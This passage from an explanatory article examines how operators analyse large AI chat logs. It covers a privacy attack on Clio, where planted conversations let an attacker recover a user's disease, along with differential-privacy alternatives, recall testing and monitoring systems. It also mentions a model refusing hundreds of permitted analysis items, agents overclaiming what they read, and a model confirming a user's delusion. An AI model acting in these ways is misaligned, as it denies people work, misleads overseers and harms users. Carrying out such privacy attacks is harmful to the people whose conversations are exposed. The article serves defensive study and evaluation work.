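|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
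| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 16% to 24% of the same chats. The 65% often quoted for this attack comes from the Qwen version. The Claude version is closest to the real system, though one of its two models was newer than the original.

The attack also became less effective as the data grew. Against the Claude version, an attacker who knew five symptoms recovered the disease from 26% of the chats in a set of 1,000 conversations, 8% in a set of 10,000 and 2% in a set of 100,000. Even 2% matters if, as Annamalai and colleagues argue, privacy has to hold for everyone in the data, including unusual people.

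In a test across all four versions, the auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted the disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score. The reasons it gave for these scores were that the descriptions contained no names and that the ages, genders and illnesses were common. But in combination, these details could identify someone the attacker already knew about.

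### The audit and the reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. They say the company commented on how feasible such an attack would be, acknowledged the overall risk, and was exploring remedies, including better filtering of sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio.

For the pilot, Anthropic commissioned an audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks to work with the cluster descriptions Anthropic planned to publish and a document describing the privacy harms it wanted to prevent. They couldn't identify any user or find any of those harms.

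One Clio cluster could be linked to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy breach, since the project had many unrelated users. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and to change how Clio writes descriptions.

Anthropic also considered whether someone could plant conversations, and judged this possible but far too difficult for the reward. An outsider wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, be grouped into the right cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

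Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. A dishonest researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could have inside knowledge of a study and plant conversations. Anthropic had assessed planted conversations and malicious researchers separately, but not together. Annamalai and colleagues also doubt that the number of conversations required would stop an attacker, because malicious users reportedly already generate traffic on that scale.

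The audit is good evidence that the published descriptions are safe, but it didn't test what would happen if someone tampered with a study's data. The attack tested this, but with the target's conversation guaranteed to be in the data. If a real study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker seeking one particular conversation would fail 99.9% of the time even without Clio's four protections. Sampling gives less protection to someone who has discussed the same illness in dozens of conversations.

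The privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines argued in *Research highlight* that improvised protections like Clio's are easy to overrate. He still thought that Clio might not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because of sampling and partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. Anthropic published the pilot's clusters in August 2026, so the second reason no longer holds.

### What differential privacy guarantees

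Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that limits how much any one conversation can affect what a system publishes. Let E be any possible result, such as the appearance of a cluster about a rare disease. For any two sets of data that differ by one conversation, the system must satisfy

P(E with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(E without it) + δ

and the same must hold with the two sets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure.

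Suppose δ is zero and a cluster about the disease would have a 1% chance of appearing without your conversation. If ε is 0.04, adding your conversation can raise that chance to at most 1.04%. If ε is 1, the limit is 2.7%. If ε is 5, the chance could rise to more than 99%, so the guarantee gives you almost no protection.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that resembles Clio and has this guarantee. The system adds random noise when it chooses the cluster centres and counts their members, and skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description from the top keywords alone. That model never receives the conversations, so the guarantee holds even if a model fails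 to follow its instructions to protect privacy.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. With ε at 25, the attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. With ε at 50, they were right 58% to 100% of the time. Both values are too large to guarantee much privacy in theory, but at 25 the noise still made the attack less accurate.

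### What the noise hides

Urania loses a lot of detail as its privacy protection gets stronger. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified copy of Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Without noise, Urania found 91% of the topics that the Clio copy found. It found 72% with a total ε of 17 and 8% with a total of 5. Between those two totals, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

The descriptions also became vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" wasn't on the keyword list. A model comparing the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more likely than the model to notice the missing detail.

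An investigator would probably miss the cases she most needs to find. At the strictest setting, the noise typically changes a keyword's count by about 7. With 200 keywords on the list, the noise would usually give at least one unused keyword a count above 20. If only three conversations in a cluster mention passwords, that keyword is unlikely to appear in the cluster's description. A new kind of misuse may not have a keyword at all. Tuning can't fully solve this, because a system that reliably revealed a single dangerous conversation would break the privacy guarantee.

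Urania's privacy guarantee also applies per conversation rather than per person. If someone has ten conversations in the data, the limit on what those conversations can jointly reveal is looser, with an ε ten times as large.

Later work has made the guarantee stronger. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept the total ε to 0.04 or less, probably with the help of random sampling, and still obtained about 800 clusters. But they couldn't check the classifications by reading conversations, so they treat the results as showing directions and rough rankings, not precise amounts. They also analysed only text, which would reveal little about what a user wanted if the user uploaded two pictures and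 typed "make this look like this".

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the analyst's questions to choose a set of attributes, sorts conversations into categories for each attribute, and releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. An analyst could use this table to estimate how often phishing requests are in German, which separate cluster descriptions can't show. On WildChat, SHIP's answers to factual questions about the data were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier method.

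SHIP also uses a model to replace rare categories that noise removes. The model generates the replacements from general knowledge, so "phishing" could appear in the table even if few users asked for it. Rare categories that the model doesn't generate remain missing, however, and SHIP still has trouble with long conversations that keep changing topic.

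## Testing what inspection misses and how far it scales

The phishing investigator read 500 conversations from promising clusters and found 300 of the 2,000 phishing conversations in her log. She won't know that 1,700 remain unless she tests for them. On a larger service she would probably miss a bigger share, because she would have more conversations to search and the same amount of time to read them. Her reading time limits her more than the mapping software or the cost of running the models.

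### How many conversations a map can draw

In 2024, Deng and colleagues limited the WildVis map to 1,500 conversations per dataset, partly because more dots would overlap. Their search page retrieves at most 10,000 matches per search. JailbreakHunter can draw far more because it uses the display technology from *WizMap* (2023), which handles millions of points in a browser. Jin and colleagues warned, however, that performance might suffer above 10 million.

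Newer software has raised this limit. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source viewer from Apple and reports its speed on artificial data. On a computer with an M1 Pro chip, the viewer redrew 4 million points 60 times a second and more than 10 million points 25 times a second, which is fast enough for dragging and zooming.

The picture in that test was 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, or 2.56 million in all. Ten million points would average about four per pixel, so nobody could pick out a single conversation without zooming in. The viewer can also draw density contours, and it links the map to charts and a table, so an analyst can filter the points by language or date first. Ren and colleagues haven't run a user study, so it isn't known whether analysts find more with 10 million points than with 1,500.

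A map can also show clusters instead of conversations, as Clio's does. A billion conversations in clusters of 1,000 would need only a million points, which current software can draw easily.

### How many clusters a person can read

Someone still has to read the clusters' names and descriptions. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 clusters take more than eight hours.

| Conversations in the log | Clusters of 100 | Time to read them all | Conversations per cluster with only 1,000 clusters |
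|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 8 hours | 100 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 83 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 83,000 hours | 1 million |

Reading for 83,000 hours would take about 40 people a year. Larger clusters would take less time to review, but reviewers would miss more. A campaign of 5,000 conversations would make up 0.5% of a cluster of a million, probably too little to affect the cluster's title.

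A tree reduces the number of titles an analyst must read to find any one cluster. If every category has ten subcategories, ten million clusters need seven levels, and she can reach a particular cluster by reading 70 titles in 35 minutes. But she has to pick the right branch seven times, and the titles near the top are vague. If she picks correctly 80% of the time at each level, she reaches the right cluster only 21% of the time.

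It is more practical for a reviewer to sort the clusters by a harm score and read only the first thousand. What she misses then depends mostly on the score and much less on the map.

### What the computing costs

The models' work is cheaper than the analyst's. All but $3.81 of Tamkin and colleagues' 2024 estimate for Clio, $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, pays for summarising the conversations, and anyone can update that part with current prices:

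cost = N × (1,300 × p + 100 × q) / 1,000,000

Here N is the number of conversations, and p and q are the prices in dollars per million input and output tokens. The estimate assumes 1,300 input tokens per conversation, including the model's instructions, and 100 output tokens. At Claude 3 Haiku's 2024 prices of $0.25 and $1.25, the total is $45.

The remaining $3.81, for the titles and the tree, looks too low. It allows about 1,000 tokens for naming each cluster, but Claude reads 100 summaries to write a title, which would come to 10,000 tokens at 100 tokens each. Correcting this raises the total to about $76. Paying an analyst $50 an hour to read the resulting 1,000 clusters would still cost more than five times as much, about $417. At the same rates, a billion conversations would cost about $760,000 for the models and $4.2 million for the reading.

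More recent work shows that cheap models can handle harder analysis than Clio's summaries. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) used models to look for recurring failures in sets of agent runs. A report on one set cost $71 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $18 with GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights anyone can download. A model acting as judge preferred the cheaper report.

However, this kind of analysis costs much more per item than Clio's. The set contained about 250 runs, so even the cheaper report cost about 7 cents a run, compared with a twentieth of a cent per conversation for Clio. At that rate, a billion conversations would cost about $70 million. An operator can afford to summarise all of its traffic, but probably has to choose which part to study this closely.

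### Problems too rare to form a cluster

If a problem occurs in one conversation in a million, a random sample of a million has a 63% chance of containing at least one case:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

A single case can't form a cluster, so the analyst would need more data: 50 million conversations to expect 50 cases. Clio could process them for about $24,000, based on the 2024 cost estimate, but at 100 conversations per cluster, the analyst would have 500,000 clusters to read. The 50 cases would also have to resemble one another, or the algorithm would scatter them among clusters about other things.

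Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding single extreme cases and can't prove that a behaviour is absent, so they recommend using other methods alongside it.

A later study that used Clio shows how much a search that finds nothing can still have missed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. Severe cases of the first kind, such as Claude confirming a delusion, made up 0.076% of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations, which is plenty for clustering.

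They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found none for moral judgements. When a sample of n contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is two per million here. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the size Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, that would be 200 cases a day. Even this limit assumes the models would have recognised every case, and people who act on bad advice may never return to the conversation to mention it.

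### Planting known cases

An investigator can measure recall most directly by adding conversations she already knows are harmful and counting how many her team finds. For example, she could mix 100 phishing conversations into the log before Clio summarises it, then have colleagues who don't know which ones she added search the log as usual. If they find 15 of the 100, her best estimate of recall is 15%, and the true figure is probably between 9% and 23%.

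She can also trace at which step the other 85 were missed. Perhaps Claude's summaries mentioned the request for passwords in 90 of the 100, but only 40 landed in clusters whose titles suggested fraud, and her colleagues opened the clusters that held 15 of those. Better summaries would then help very little, so she should ask for more specific titles or sort the clusters by a score that doesn't depend on the title.

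The recall estimate depends on how well the planted cases represent real ones. A hundred versions of one email would form their own cluster and make recall look excellent, so the planted cases should vary in wording, language and length as much as real ones do. They also shouldn't all come from earlier finds on the map, since those are the kind it is good at revealing. Planting can't measure recall for a problem that nobody has recognised yet, because nobody would know what to plant.

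Recent models do extremely well on some tests of this kind. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested whether models could identify which planted group of messages was responsible for the harm in a conversation. GPT-6 Astra named exactly the right group in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all 1,779 that it answered but refused the other 741, so its success rate was 71% if refusals count as misses. Anyone who uses a model to read harmful traffic should check how often it refuses, because refusals can easily be left out of the statistics.

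Those models were given a harmful conversation, which is much easier than having to find one among a million ordinary ones. They also did badly at predicting whether the model in the conversation would go on to act. Among the harmful conversations alone, their scores were close to chance.

### Reading a sample of what looks clean

Planting phishing conversations in the data tests the method only on examples the investigator already knows about. To learn about the real phishing she missed, she also has to read conversations she had no reason to open.

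She reads 300 random conversations from the clusters that looked harmless and finds no phishing. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the conversations in those clusters could still be phishing, or about 10,000 in a log of a million. She already knows of 300 cases, so her recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. In fact 1,700 cases remain, about 0.17% of the unread conversations, and a sample of 300 has a 60% chance of missing them all. To bring the limit down to 100 conversations in a million, she would have to read 30,000 without finding a case, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

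She can learn more from the same effort by sampling where misses are likely. She reads 300 conversations at random from the 20,000 unread ones that mention a bank or a password, and 15 are phishing. That suggests about 1,000 cases among the 20,000, with a plausible range of roughly 600 to 1,600. She therefore missed at least 600 or so, and her recall is at most about a third. She can't say how low it might be, because the other 980,000 unread conversations may contain more phishing.

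### Comparing methods at equal reading time

A recall of 15% may be poor or the best anyone could do in the time. To find out, the investigator can spend the same number of hours on the map, keyword search, a classifier and random reading, then compare their recall.

Time spent browsing a cluster map has to count as reading time. Going through 1,000 cluster descriptions at 30 seconds each takes 500 minutes, enough time to read 500 conversations at a minute each. Someone who spends those minutes on the conversations a classifier scores highest may find 260 phishing emails before the map user opens a single conversation.

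What each method adds also matters more than its total. If the map leads to only 210 phishing conversations but 95 of them belong to campaigns the classifier missed, the map is worth keeping. Random reading will find only about one case in 500, but it shows how common the problem is without bias from a score or search term, and it might find something nobody was looking for.

The overlap between two methods gives a rough estimate of the total number of cases. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose there are 2,000 phishing conversations. A search finds 200 and the map finds 300, with 60 in both. The map found 30% of the search's cases, so if it also found 30% of all cases, the total would be 300/0.3, or 1,000. That is half the true figure because both methods tend to find the blatant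 cases, so the estimate is likely a minimum.

### Classifiers on every conversation

When there is too much traffic for people to browse, software has to check all of it. Some checks don't need a language model. For example, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests using a simple program to pick out runs that hit a limit. Operators use classifiers to find harmful or misleading content.

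When a problem is rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. A classifier that catches 90% of the phishing in the investigator's log and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag 1,800 phishing conversations and 9,980 harmless ones, so only 15% of its flags would be right. If the problem occurred in one conversation in a million, the same classifier would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real case. Misuse is far more common in benchmarks than in real traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at settings that may flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A 10% rate would mean nearly 100,000 false alarms in the investigator's log.

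One solution is to filter conversations with a cheap model, rate the rest with a stronger one, and then cluster the results. In Sharma and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the others as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of harm, and described the behaviour. The researchers then grouped the descriptions using Clio's method. For distorted beliefs, they analysed 132 cluster descriptions from 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe. A person could read those in just over an hour, compared with 125 hours if all 1.5 million conversations were grouped into clusters of 100.

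When the analyst can define the problem in advance, this order of work seems clearly better than clustering everything. But filtering loses some relevant cases. The screening model passed on to the second model almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any measure. If three steps in a row each kept 90% of the relevant cases, 73% would reach the analyst.

The published accuracy of the second step doesn't show how many severe cases it catches. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

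In separate data from users who had rated Claude's responses, the conversations that classifiers flagged as having moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. An engineer whose map showed only thumbs-down ratings would therefore have thought these conversations better than average.

### Summaries of summaries

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can't tell whether a request to click a button comes from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which produces fake clicks on advertisements. The user's other requests might show which it is, but they can be too long to read together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic handles this problem when Claude operates a computer.

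A model reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, fit into a single prompt. A model uses them to write a report that describes the user's activity, assigns it a level of harm and cites typical interactions. Staff read the report, and if they agree that it suggests a violation, they check the cited interactions and a random sample. The random sample is a sensible precaution because the model cites interactions that support its own report.

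Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the user had done harm. Sumers and colleagues found the longer reports very reliable in practice. They also measured the precision and recall of the harm levels against the staff's decisions, but published neither figure. The staff had started from the reports, so the measured recall probably leaves out any harm that was missing from a report.

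The system can find some problems that its instructions don't cover. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. But it usually studies one user at a time, and Anthropic uses it alongside Clio, which looks for patterns across many users.

### Models that investigate and report to people

The newest systems give models more of the analyst's work. In Insights Generator, scout agents read a sample of runs and suggest patterns, and investigator agents each test one suggestion on every run. The report includes only confirmed patterns, with the share of runs affected and links to examples. In one report on difficult exam questions, the model had used Python for 112 of its wrong answers. In 94 of those, the code ran without an error but calculated the wrong thing, so a count of error messages would have missed them.

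Testing each pattern on the whole set gives a much better estimate of its prevalence than a few examples would. But an investigator can test only the patterns that scouts suggest, and scouts read only samples. If they read 50 runs, they have a 61% chance of missing a problem that affects 1% of the whole set.

Manglik and colleagues gave the reports to software engineers, which is a more useful test than asking whether the reports look good. Six engineers had 90 minutes to improve a spreadsheet agent using a report, and they raised its score from 27.0% to 57.4% on average. Six others, using a report from a simpler group of agents, reached 43.2%. On longer professional tasks, the gap was about two percentage points and could have been due to chance. Each group shared a single report, so one unusually good report could explain part of the spreadsheet result.

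None of this measures recall. The study calculated how many patterns each system covered, but it took the list of patterns from the systems' own reports, so a failure that every system missed wouldn't lower any system's score. Expert opinion can't replace a measure of recall either, because 12 experts who rated 23 findings agreed only slightly more than by chance (0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

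An operator should also check that the model read what it was supposed to read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to check this without relying on another model's judgement. Software records every line that tools return to the agent. A file counts as touched if the agent received at least one line that appears nowhere else, but a planted passage counts as read only if the agent received all of it. An agent that read only the first line of each of 10,000 conversations would have touched them all while missing nearly all of their content.

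Reading a whole collection and answering a question about it remains hard. *CorpusQA* (2026) gave a human expert 90 minutes for each question. The expert failed all 12 questions on collections of 4 million tokens (about 4,000 short conversations) and all 12 on collections of 10 million. An agent with a memory, built on a small open model, correctly answered 25.0% of the first set and 16.7% of the second. Today's strongest models would presumably do better, but the result is a reason not to trust a fluent report just because no person could have read all the material.

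Automated investigation can be very cheap when the model writes tests instead of reading everything. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an agent looked for groups of faulty documents in a large collection of Slovak web pages, for $2.21 to $2.84 per run. It turned its findings into checks that run without a model. A native speaker then labelled 255 documents, typically 19 for each finding. Even if all 19 were faulty, the true share for that finding could be as low as 85%. According to the study, the recall of every check is unknown.

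Another weakness of the study's alarms for changes in prevalence was that they were set for the whole collection. When the researchers tried them on a single crawl of the web, ordinary variation set off all seven. The phishing investigator would have the same trouble if she set an alert using a year of traffic and then ran it on one afternoon's.

For now, automated reading can replace most of the browsing, but people still need to read some of the original conversations. This can be awkward in a long analysis. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a grouping step in Docent that works from earlier notes on each transcript. Transluce says each step can cite only the items it received directly. A final step that received only notes therefore can't cite the transcripts behind them, so anyone checking its claims has to trace them back through the plan.
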